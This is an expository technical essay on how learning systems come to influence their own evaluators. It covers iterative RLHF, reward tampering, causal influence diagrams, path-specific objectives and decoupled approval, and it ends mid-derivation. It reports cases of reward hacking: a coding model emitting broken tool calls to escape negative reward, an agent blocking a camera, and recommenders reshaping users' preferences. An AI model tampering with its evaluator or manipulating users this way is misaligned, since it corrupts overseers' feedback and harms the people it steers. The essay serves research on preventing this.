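# When ignoring a system's influence on its evaluator is safe and when it is harmful

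## How a learner comes to influence its own evaluator

In reinforcement learning, an evaluator scores a system's actions or outputs, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Textbooks take the source of the score as given, like the rules of chess. Most of what people now want from AI systems can't be scored by fixed rules, so the scores come from a person, a network trained on people's judgments, or a sensor in the system's surroundings. The system's behaviour can change any of these. Some researchers hold that training should ignore this influence, while others hold that ignoring it is what makes training go wrong.

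A company training a chat assistant might show people pairs of the assistant's answers and ask which is better in each pair. It fits a neural network to their choices, so that the network gives preferred answers higher scores, and then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly. This training changes the assistant's style, so the network now has to score answers unlike the ones it learned from. The company therefore collects judgments of the new answers, refits the network to them, and trains the assistant again. From then on, the network learns from answers that the trained assistant wrote, so the company would have ended up with a different network if the assistant had written differently.

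The assistant is the *policy*, the trained system seen as a rule that gives each possible output or action a probability. The *evaluator* is whatever produces the scores, and an evaluator that is itself a trained network is called a *reward model*. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model to human judgments and then trains the policy to score well on it. This training tends to find outputs that the reward model scores too highly. In *iterative RLHF*, the developer tries to correct those scores by refitting the reward model at intervals to new judgments of the current policy's outputs.

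A learner can influence its evaluator at short intervals. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), each round has two policy updates and one reward-model update. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model learns from the policy's own samples in every training batch, just before the policy's update. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a related process at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software. Cursor serves a version of its coding model Composer to customers, turns their reactions into rewards, and ships a retrained version as often as every five hours.

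### Three channels of influence

A policy can affect which of its outputs get judged, change the judge, or alter the score before it is recorded.

A policy can affect what gets judged, as happened when Cursor trained Composer. The model calls tools, for instance to read a file or run a command, and Cursor's engineers at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Discarded examples never brought a negative reward, so the model learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also drifted towards asking clarifying questions where an edit was risky, because code it did not write could not count against it. The engineers then began to count broken calls as failures and changed the reward for edits. In ordinary iterative RLHF, the policy can have a less obvious influence of this kind without exploiting any loophole. If it stops writing terse answers, nobody judges terse answers,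 and the refitted reward model scores them on old evidence or none.

When the evaluator is a person, the policy can change how that person evaluates it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) describes a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and trains on the replies. The assistant may learn behaviour that makes the user rate it more generously or have preferences that follow simpler rules. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives a numerical example in which a system can either show a user, Bob, conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob initially rates the content at −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. The total is therefore −100 after one showing, zero after two and +100 after three, so over any horizon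 longer than two steps, the policy with the highest total shows Bob conspiracy content every time.

A system can also gain a more favorable evaluator without changing anyone's mind, by changing who does the evaluating. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes changes in users' interests from changes in who the users are. A news outlet that publishes inflammatory material may drive away moderate readers, and its click rate then rises because the remaining readers are more likely to click.

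Altering the record changes the feedback that reaches the training algorithm without changing the judge's opinion. In the simplest case in Uesato and colleagues, a button adds a fixed amount to whatever feedback comes in. In a small grid-world test in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), the intended behaviour is to score with one block, but ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy that blocks the camera and then scores twice. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) sorts such cases by whether the agent interferes with the reward function (its code, or the feedback that trains it) or with the information that the function receives about the world. From here on, *tampering* means raising one's score by changing the evaluator or its readings instead of doing the task better. By this definition, both Bob's recommender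 and the camera-blocking policy tamper.

### The direct part and the steering term

One line of notation covers all of these cases. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and φ for the evaluator's, and let J(θ, φ) be the average score that the policy earns from that evaluator. (In RLHF, J also subtracts a penalty for straying far from a reference model.) The evaluator depends on the policy, so write φ*(θ) for the evaluator that results from policy θ. The learner's full objective is then

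F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)).

The policy's parameters enter this expression in two places, and so the gradient, the direction in which a small change of θ raises F fastest, has two parts:

∇F(θ) = ∂J/∂θ + (dφ*/dθ)ᵀ ∂J/∂φ, evaluated at φ = φ*(θ).

The direct part, ∂J/∂θ, measures how the score changes when the policy changes and the evaluator stays fixed. The other part, the *steering term*, is the product of ∂J/∂φ, how much the score changes when the evaluator changes, and dφ*/dθ, how much the evaluator changes when the policy changes. An update that ignores this influence uses only the direct part, although the evaluator still changes in response to the policy.

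Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, derive this split for the case where φ*(θ) is the reward model that best fits judgments of the policy's outputs. They assume a single best fit that moves smoothly as the policy changes, and they acknowledge that large neural reward models do not satisfy their convexity condition globally. When the evaluator is a human judge or a camera, no one is fitting a model. The notation still applies, but there may be no known way to compute the derivative dφ*/dθ.

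Consider a toy example with invented numbers. Let θ be the extra length of an assistant's answers and φ the credit that the reward model gives per unit of length. The learner's score is J = φθ − θ²/2, where θ²/2 is the penalty for straying. Suppose that raters tire of long answers, so refitting the reward model gives φ* = 1 − θ/2. A learner that follows only the direct part of the gradient, with a refit after each round, ends at θ = 2/3. The steering term is −θ/2, and a learner that includes it stops earlier, at θ = 1/2, with a slightly higher score (0.25 against 0.22).

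Suppose instead that raters acquire a taste for length, with φ* = 1 + θ/4. The direct part alone leads to θ = 4/3. The steering term is now positive, and including it leads to θ = 2, because longer answers teach raters to reward length more. The term restrained the policy in the first case, but here it rewards the policy for influencing its raters. F measures the recorded score in both cases, and the algebra doesn't show which length serves the reader.

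### Two meanings of "myopic"

The two sides of the dispute use "myopic" to mean different things. Uesato and colleagues, like the *MONA* team, call a learner myopic when it trains each action only on its immediate score, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. This is *short-horizon optimisation*. Gauthier and colleagues call an update myopic when it treats the evaluator as constant even though the policy's outputs will change it, however many steps ahead the policy plans. This is a *fixed-evaluator update*. By contrast, a *foresighted update* includes the steering term.

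A task with two turns shows how the meanings differ. On turn one, the system can answer immediately, which earns 1 on each turn. It can prepare, which earns nothing on turn one and 3 on turn two. Or it can press a button that does nothing for the task but adds 5 to the reading for turn one, and then earn 1 on turn two. The table gives the total that each kind of learner would maximise.

| Choice on turn one | Turn one only, evaluator fixed | Both turns, evaluator fixed | Turn one only, evaluator's response counted | Both turns, evaluator's response counted |
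|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | **1** | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Prepare | 0 | **3** | 0 | 3 |
| Press the button | 0 | 1 | **5** | **6** |

A learner that optimises over both turns but treats the evaluator as fixed prepares, because it accounts for later effects on the task but not for the button's effect on the reading. A learner that optimises only for turn one, and trains on whatever reading comes back, presses the button. Its short horizon doesn't prevent this, because the tampering takes effect before the score arrives. Uesato and colleagues make the same point more generally. With a discount factor of zero, a standard algorithm maximises the judge's approval of an action plus the expected distortion the action causes, so a large enough distortion determines which action the algorithm favours.

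A short horizon removes any influence that benefits the learner only later. A learner that counts only the next rating would leave Bob alone, because it would lose 100 on the first showing.

### Incentives and side effects

A learner can influence its evaluator whether or not it gains by doing so. An optimal policy has a *control incentive* over a variable when its actions can change that variable and the change in turn raises the objective. Influence that the objective does not reward is a *side effect*.

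Krueger and colleagues build a game that shows how an incentive can exist in an environment without influencing the learner. In each round an agent either cooperates or defects, and its score depends on its current and previous actions. Defecting adds ½ to the current score and takes 1 off the next, so cooperating gives a higher total over many rounds. But a learner with a discount factor of zero maximises only the current score, so it defects. The paper calls the incentive to cooperate *present* but *hidden*. It notes that removing or hiding an incentive does not prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally. Doing so also doesn't create an incentive to keep people as they are. Krueger and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a system that worked to preserve its users' preferences would also have to shield them from good arguments.

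In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) state that the absence of a control incentive over something makes a system safe only if that thing is *stable*, meaning that undirected influence is unlikely to damage it. A policy with no control incentive over a user's political beliefs, for example, may still shift them systematically while pursuing something else. They compare a stable thing to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right spots but survives fumbling, and even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, but they offer no proof and call proving stability an open challenge.

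Authors draw the line between incentive and side effect in different places, so they can seem to contradict one another. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence whenever every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would have without the system. In one of their examples, a recommender that looks one step ahead always picks clickbait because it earns the most engagement now, and users later lose faith in the recommendations. They count this as an incentive for influence, but under the narrower definition used here it is a side effect, because the users' loss of faith does not raise the score that the recommender maximises. The harm is the same under either definition, but the remedy may differ. A longer horizon gives this recommender a reason to stop, whereas it would make Bob's case worse.

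### The two positions

Those who want the objective to ignore the learner's influence on its evaluator argue that a learner that gains nothing by changing its evaluator has no reason to look for ways to do so, however capable it becomes. Other defences depend on someone noticing the tampering and penalising it, and a sufficiently inventive policy may find a form that nobody recognises. Everitt and colleagues therefore look for designs in which tampering is not a means to reward, and describe them as robust to arbitrary increases in capability. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt train the agent only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through the part of the world it should leave alone. On this view, the evaluator may still change, but the training objective should never reward the policy for changing it.

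The argument for counting the influence starts from a feedback loop. A reward model fitted to limited data overrates some outputs, and a policy trained against it as though it were fixed will learn to produce them. Those outputs then fill the data for the next refit. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this can reinforce the errors the policy exploits, round after round, a failure they call *alignment collapse*. On their analysis, a policy that took the next refit into account would favour outputs that the reward model currently underrates over those it overrates. They therefore put the steering term back into training as a correction to the reward that the policy maximises.

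## The causal argument for cutting the path from action to evaluator

A developer who expects tampering can add a penalty for it, but the penalty is part of the evaluator, so a policy that replaces its reward function may remove the penalty too. Everitt and colleagues raise this problem for reward functions that take an agent's whole history as input. Such a function can give no reward for faked observations, but it has no effect once it has been replaced. They also doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process would work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

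The alternative is an objective that does not reward the policy for changing its evaluator. Researchers look for such objectives by diagramming the causal paths from an action to its score.

### Causal influence diagrams and the control incentive

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Its decision nodes are the agent's actions, its utility nodes are the quantities whose expected sum the agent maximises, and its chance nodes are all the other variables. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents causal influence, while an arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it acts.

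In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) draw such a diagram for a system that selects posts for a social media feed. The choice of posts is the decision, the user's opinions are a chance node, and the number of clicks is the utility. Posts affect clicks directly, because some are more appealing than others, and indirectly, by influencing the user's opinions.

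Whether the system has a reason to change those opinions depends on how one defines an incentive. An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), defined it in terms of the variables an agent would gain from setting at will. Carey and colleagues object that this definition includes events the agent can't bring about, such as the immediate resignation of a chess program's opponent. Their *control incentive* counts only influence that runs through the agent's own decision.

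The formal definition compares two utilities. Let X(d) be the value that a variable X would take if the decision were d. Let U(X(d)) be the total utility when X takes that value but everything else responds to the decision the agent actually makes. A control incentive over X exists if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation c that can arise and some alternative decision d for which

E[U(X(d)) | c] ≠ E[U | c].

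Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user with their original opinions would click on six posts if shown balanced ones and five if shown sensational ones. Balanced posts don't change the user's opinions, but sensational posts do, and the user then clicks on nine of them. The best policy therefore shows sensational posts and gets nine clicks. If the user had kept their original opinions, the same posts would have gotten only five. Because changing the user's opinions increases the number of clicks, the system has a control incentive over those opinions.

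For a diagram with one decision, we can check for such incentives without any numbers. The diagram allows a control incentive over X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. If no path leads from the decision to X, the agent can't affect X, and if no path leads from X to a utility node, X can't affect the total utility. In either case, the two sides of the inequality are equal.

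*Agent Incentives* (2021) shows that this criterion is sound and complete. Completeness means that whenever the path exists, some set of probabilities on that diagram produces the incentive. The actual probabilities may not, since a variable need not depend on every variable with an arrow into it. Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to rule incentives out.

A designer can't do much to stop posts from affecting opinions, but can change what the system is rewarded for. Carey and colleagues propose rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's *original* opinions. In the example, balanced posts then get a reward of 6 and sensational posts get 5, however the user changes afterwards, so the best policy is to show balanced posts. This removes the path from the user's later opinions to the system's utility, and so removes the incentive to change those opinions. The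 system can still influence the user, however. If the user had originally preferred sensational posts, the system would have shown them and changed the user's opinions, without gaining anything from the change.

The steering term measures the effect along this path. The learner's full objective was J(θ, φ*(θ)), where the evaluator φ* depends on the policy θ. Replacing φ*(θ) in the objective with an evaluator that does not depend on θ makes the steering term zero, even though the real evaluator still responds to the policy. The designs that follow differ mainly in what they substitute for φ*(θ).

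### Scoring the future with today's reward function

The simplest substitute is the agent's current reward function. An ordinary agent planning at time k maximises Σ R(Sₜ; φₜ), scoring each future state Sₜ with the reward function in force at time t. Under *current-reward-function optimisation*, the agent instead maximises Σ R(Sₜ; φₖ), scoring every future state with the function it has at time k. Such an agent gains nothing by installing a more generous reward function, because it doesn't use the new function to score its current plans. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite any of their own code, including their reward function.

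But tomorrow's reward function will still govern what the agent does tomorrow. If a user changes the reward from rocks to diamonds halfway through a task, the agent may spend the first half carrying rocks to a goal and the second half clearing them away. An agent that foresees this has a reason to prevent the change, because doing so would keep its later actions serving its present goal. In the diagram, a path runs from today's action to tomorrow's reward function, then to tomorrow's action, and then to states that today's function scores. An agent can instead ignore the coming change and choose each action as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions, which removes the path.

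Everitt and colleagues compare the designs in a small grid world. The agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, but passing the user corrects it to reward diamonds. Two other squares let the agent switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1.

- An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.
- An agent that considers its later change of goal stays away from the user and the switches, and gathers rocks.
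- An agent that ignores the change leaves the switches alone, doesn't avoid the user, and gathers diamonds as intended.

The last agent also has no reason to leave its route to be corrected, so its success depends on the user being on that route.

These results assume that certain arrows are missing from the diagram. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. The reward function must also score states of the world rather than its own later versions. For the agent that considers its change of goal, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world works. If it did, the agent might alter the function to learn from the user's reaction.

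The choice between the two agents depends on which risk worries the designer more. An agent that considers changes to its reward function protects the function from accidents, while one that ignores them lets the user make corrections. The training algorithm may determine by default which kind of agent results. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which values an action as if the best-known actions will follow it, may naturally ignore such changes. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions that actually follow, may naturally take them into account.

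A round of iterative RLHF resembles training that ignores the policy's influence on its evaluator, because the policy is not rewarded for its effect on the next refit of the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues blame this same fixed-evaluator update for alignment collapse. The two positions therefore conflict over a procedure already in use, and the causal argument supports that procedure only as protection against deliberate steering of the evaluator.

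### Reward functions that the agent cannot steer

An agent that ignores future corrections can't prepare for them. Even if it knows its user will probably ask for diamonds tomorrow, it has no reason to keep them within reach today. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn their reward function while pursuing it, and ask when such an agent can take account of what it will learn without steering the result.

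In one thought experiment, an agent is told to maximise a reward described in an envelope. If someone filled the envelope an hour ago, the agent can only find out what it contains. If someone will fill it an hour from now, the agent can write the message itself. The instruction could instead refer to the reward that *would have been* in the envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but doing so gives it no information about what the envelope would have contained.

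Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not choose. Let h be the agent's history of actions and observations, μ the environment it is in, and R a candidate reward function. The process is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

for some rule P(R | μ) that is fixed in advance. The agent's actions can change its evidence about μ, but not which reward function goes with each μ.

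A weaker condition is that the agent can't change the *expected* reward function by choosing a different policy. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *unriggable*. Their chess example shows why this may not be enough. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent receives the reward function for winning with that colour. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions without swapping the colours. Either way, each reward function has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does better to swap them and lose on purpose, because losing is much easier than winning.

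If the agent can change the expected reward function, it may accept a lower reward under every reward function it is learning about. In another example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker, which gives a reward of 10, or a doctor, which gives 1. The mother will certainly answer "banker" and the father "doctor". Suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by one point under both reward functions. The child still asks her and ends up with 9 instead of 1, although asking the father would have been better under either function taken alone. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process leads to this kind of loss after some relabelling of its reward functions.

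They also turn the example into a grid world, with money one step away in one direction and a stethoscope one step away in the other. Each move costs 0.1. The mother is farther away than the father, and an agent that asks neither gives each career equal weight. The "standard" agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. The "counterfactual" agent adopts the answer it would have received under a fixed default policy of walking to the mother. The researchers stipulate that the mother's answer is correct and train each agent 1,000 times with Q-learning.

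| Parents' answers | Standard agent's best policy | Its score by its own reward | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walk to the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
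| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The counterfactual agent can't do worse in this comparison, because the mother's answer is defined as correct. The standard agent's errors are more informative. In the first row, it walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because its reward changes only when it hears the answer. In the second row, it avoids both parents because either answer would leave it with a reward function that yields less reward.

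Everitt and colleagues apply the same counterfactual method to their rocks and diamonds example. The agent predicts the reward function it would have ended up with under a safe default policy, such as walking to the user and staying there, and maximises that function. They also describe an agent that treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and infers it from what the user does. In both designs, influencing the user's feedback can help the agent only by making the feedback more informative. That is usually desirable, but it could give the agent a reason to interrogate its user forcefully.

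Each design has a further drawback. The agent that infers the intended function needs the designer to supply a model of how feedback relates to what the user wants, since the agent never observes the intended reward and can't check the model against it. The counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the default policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest making such agents ignore future changes to the learning process, so that the user can replace a process that goes wrong.

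An uninfluenceable process can also learn the wrong thing. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same optimal behaviour, if the set of possible environments is large enough. The chess agent's process is unriggable, so some uninfluenceable process would also lead it to lose on purpose. Cutting the path prevents the agent from choosing its objective, but someone still has to specify a good one. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A designer who wants a guarantee against rigging therefore has to settle a great deal beforehand, and developers use iterative RLHF largely because they can't do that.

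### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt generalise these designs from evaluators to any part of the world that an agent should not use as a means. They call a part of the world *subtle* if it is hard to specify a reward for it, *manipulable* if deliberate action on it can easily do harm, and *delicate* if it is both.

Subtlety can have several causes. There may be no defensible ranking of a user's political views, or the designers may not trust themselves to write one down. Designers may be unable to enforce a reward because the delicate thing is the reward function itself. The law may forbid the agent from pursuing a particular outcome, such as a particular market price. Designers may also want to separate roles, as when a judge applies the law without considering the political consequences.

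The method separates an action's direct effect on the return from its effect through Z, the delicate part of the world. For an action a, the ordinary objective is U(a, Z(a)), which includes both effects. The *path-specific objective* is U(a, Z(ā)), where Z takes the value it would have had under some default action ā. The agent therefore gets credit for all of its action's effects except those that pass through Z.

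The designer then has to decide what value Z would "naturally" have had. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt offer three ways to fill it in:

- A *policy baseline* simulates how Z would develop under a policy the designer trusts. They consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- A *state baseline* uses a rule for how Z tends to change by itself, such as a gradual drift in a user's tastes.
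- A *fixed state* keeps Z at its present value, which is reasonable if the designer can record that value and expects it to change little.

The imputed value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the agent will again have an incentive to influence the evaluator. Several earlier designs are special cases of this approach. Current-reward-function optimisation uses a fixed state, while counterfactual reward functions use a policy baseline. Decoupled approval also uses a policy baseline, which is the agent's own policy, but samples from it separately from the action taken.

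In the paper's main example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent would arrive late by the long path, and a person is blocking the short one. The agent can clear the short path by pushing the person into the river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Earns 1, ends | Earns 1, ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Earns 10, ends |
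| Barge | Person falls into the river, earns 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, earning 10. A path-specific agent with a fixed state evaluates each plan as if the person stayed on the path. Barging and then taking the short way would then earn nothing, because the imagined person still blocks it. The long way earns 1, so the agent chooses that. If a designer could add a penalty of 11 for barging, the ordinary agent's behaviour would score −1 and the path-specific agent's would score 1. The path-specific agent behaves well without that penalty.

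If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way and earns 10, because it isn't trying to keep the person dry. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt test this by giving the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so that it sometimes barges by accident. When that happens, it uses the open path. It averages 1.43 by the ordinary reward and 0.9 with the penalty included. By the payoffs in the table, barging first and then taking the long way would also earn 1. The push itself doesn't reduce the agent's reward, but an agent that prefers earlier rewards avoids this plan because of the delay.

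### What the designer has to know

A path-specific objective protects only the variables that its designer included in the diagram and marked as delicate. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that it is often unclear how to divide a real setting into variables, that psychological states such as beliefs are hard to observe, and that deciding what counts as delicate is an ethical choice. Carey and colleagues add that removing the incentive over one variable achieves little if another variable acts as its proxy. If a feed's designer protects the user's opinions but not their mood, and the two change together, a system that gains from changing the mood may show the same posts as before.

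Training data can also reintroduce a protected variable. The model that predicts clicks from a user's original opinions must not include the effects of changing those opinions, but training it on people who saw long sequences of posts may introduce those effects. Carey and colleagues suggest a model that assumes posts act independently, or one trained on users who each saw a single post.

The path-specific effect also depends on what would have happened under the default action, which can't be observed once a different action is taken. Suppose an action changes how often a user visits a site, and the number of visits affects both the return and the user's later tastes. The calculation uses the actual number of visits for the return but the number under the default action for the tastes. No experiment can give the same user both histories. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt state that experiments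 can't identify these quantities, except for effects over a single time step. A designer can compute them in a simulator with further assumptions, and may be able to bound them in some other cases.

A poor estimate of Z(ā) affects the quality of the agent's behaviour more than its incentives. It still removes the control incentive, provided that it doesn't depend on the agent's action, but the agent then optimises for conditions that may not hold. For instance, a recommender that assumes fixed tastes will keep catering to a user's old interests after they have changed for reasons unrelated to its recommendations.

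The criterion applies to a single decision, but most agents act many times. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore assume a policy for the agent's later actions, so that they can analyse one decision at a time. In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues also analyse each action separately, and prove that their agent has a control incentive over the state and rewards that immediately follow an action but not over later ones. An ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive over all of them.

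### Tampering with beliefs

Protecting the reward function doesn't protect the information it receives. In another grid world from Everitt and colleagues, the reward function counts the diamonds that appear to be in the goal area, and the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The agent scores highest by covering the whole view with pictures and then walking to the goal.

One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues take from Bill Hibbard, is to score what the agent *believes* about the world instead of what its camera shows. An agent with a good predictive model can tell that a diamond that stays in view wherever it looks is a picture, so it gets no reward for the picture. But further training or the agent's own tampering can change the predictive model, and the changed model may encode the same beliefs differently. One model might represent 90% confidence that the world is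 in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the first encoding would encourage the opposite behaviour when applied to the second.

An agent that anticipates this may have an incentive to preserve its predictive model, even when further training would improve it. The solution is again for the agent to evaluate its plans with its present model and ignore that its later actions will follow a different one. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has no incentive to influence its future predictive models, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

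Even then, the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. If it misinterprets some of them, the agent can score highly by entering those belief states, without tampering with anything. Everitt and colleagues argue that the beliefs are interpretable in principle, since the agent has no reason to scramble them. But their result doesn't provide a method for interpreting them, which a designer working with a large neural network would need.

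### Whether the evaluator is stable

None of these designs prevents side effects, so Farquhar, Carey and Everitt rely on what is being protected being *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to the difference between safety and security in computing. Requiring a website's users to type "Delete my_repo" before it erases a project improves safety, because few people will type that by mistake, but not security, because an attacker can easily type it. Requiring a secret password would improve both. Path-specific objectives suit systems that are safe but not secure, where only a deliberate effort is likely to do damage.

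Reward-function code that a designer can isolate from the rest of the environment is a plausible example. A user's preferences are a less certain one. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt imagine a user who, given their present views, is most interested in content that also happens to radicalise them. A recommender with no control incentive over those views would still choose that content every time because it is the most interesting, so the harm would be as systematic as if the recommender had been optimising for it. In their recommender simulation, even a random policy causes some drift in users' preferences.

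*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines an *impact incentive* as a tendency to influence something, whether the influence helps the agent or is a side effect. The thesis gives graphical criteria for ruling out such incentives in settings with a single decision. Ruling them out takes more than removing the path from the influenced variable to utility. Rewarding the feed for predicted clicks removes the path from the user's opinions to utility, but the path from posts to opinions remains, so the posts that earn the most reward may still change those opinions.

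A reward model in iterative RLHF is exposed in the same way, since every policy affects the next refit, even if it has no incentive to. Whether the new judgments correct or reinforce the reward model's errors depends on how the developer collects those judgments and refits the model, which a causal influence diagram doesn't show.

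## Decoupled feedback: scoring an action other than the one taken

A developer who can't isolate the evaluator can still choose which action it scores. In ordinary training, the evaluator scores the action the learner takes, so an action that inflates the score also receives the inflated score. In *decoupled feedback*, the learner takes one action, the evaluator scores another, and training uses only that score. The learner may still tamper with the evaluator, but the inflated score then goes to an action that the developer picked independently of the tampering.

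### Learning from feedback that the agent can corrupt

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hypothetical house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading. The robot observes the reward for being in the shower only while it is there, with the sensor broken, so nothing it observes elsewhere can contradict the reading.

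The robot can't solve this by reasoning harder, because the reading it gets for baking cakes might be false too, not just the shower reading. Everitt and colleagues prove that if any reward function and any form of corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. Regret is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best one. The proof pairs each reward function r with its mirror image, 1 − r. A suitable form of corruption makes the two produce identical readings, so the robot behaves the same way in both cases, and whatever reward it gains in one it loses in the other.

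Some assumption about the corruption is therefore necessary. Everitt and colleagues assume that corruption depends on the agent's location, and they let the agent receive information about other locations. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask a person whether showering is useful. If at most q locations give false reports, and the agent can learn about the shower from more than 2q locations, a majority of the reports will be correct. With one bad location, three locations are enough. A single location known to be safe, such as the laboratory where engineers built the robot, would also be enough.

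*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem more generally, as a *corrupt-feedback Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, and submits a query k. The evaluator's true answer is δ(s, k). The action moves the world to a new state s′, and the agent then observes c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where c is the *corruption function*. A true reward measures how well the agent does, but the agent never sees it. For a personal assistant, c would represent the gap between the preferences a user reports and those the user would have had without manipulation.

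Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case of this definition in which the query is always the action taken (k = a), but the definition also allows the two to differ.

### Counterfactual oracles

An earlier design separated the outputs that people see from the outputs that training uses. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions but might choose answers that manipulate its readers. Occasionally, at random, their system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits to see what happens, compares the answer with the outcome, and pays the oracle accordingly. In all other cases people read the answer, and the oracle gets nothing. Its reward is

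R = I · S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, and S is a rule that pays most, on average, for reporting the expected value of F. An answer can influence people only when someone reads it, and then it earns no reward. The oracle therefore does best by predicting F as it would turn out if nobody saw the prediction.

An oracle scored only on forecasts that nobody reads learns to predict what would happen if nobody read them, which may not be the prediction its readers want. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers react to its forecasts. When a forecast is published, the company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not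 on published ones. For example, if a company would have earned 6, the network forecasts 6, and the company earns 7.8 once that forecast is published. A published forecast for that company would come true only if it were 10.5, and the network isn't trained to give that number.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the oracle with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. Only the second copy affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first. The guarantee still holds only if the automatic check resists manipulation. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second answer.

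### Decoupled approval, step by step

Counterfactual oracles learn only from the rare answers that nobody reads. Decoupled approval can learn at every step, because the supervisor scores an action other than the one taken. Uesato and colleagues motivate it with a slower procedure in which the agent describes a proposed action, a supervisor scores the description, and only then does the agent act. A tampering action would get its score before it could affect the supervisor, but the supervisor must keep pace with the agent. Decoupled approval lets the supervisor answer later, and relies on sampling the two actions independently to keep the score separate from the effects of the action taken.

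The score is an *approval* rating, which takes the action's long-term consequences into account, so the learner needs to maximise only the immediate rating. The policy-gradient version works as follows:

1. In state s, sample an action a from the policy π and carry it out.
2. Independently sample a second action k from the same policy. This is the query.
3. Ask the supervisor to rate k in state s, and record the rating, which the effects of a may have corrupted.
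4. Adjust the policy to make k more or less likely, according to the recorded rating.

If d is the recorded rating and α the step size, the update is

θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s).

Moving the policy's parameters in the direction of the vector ∇ log π(k | s), called the *score function*, makes k more likely. Setting k = a in the second step gives an ordinary policy gradient.

The guarantee covers corruption that adds the same amount to the rating of every query. The action taken may determine that amount, c, but the query may not. The expected update direction is then

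E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)].

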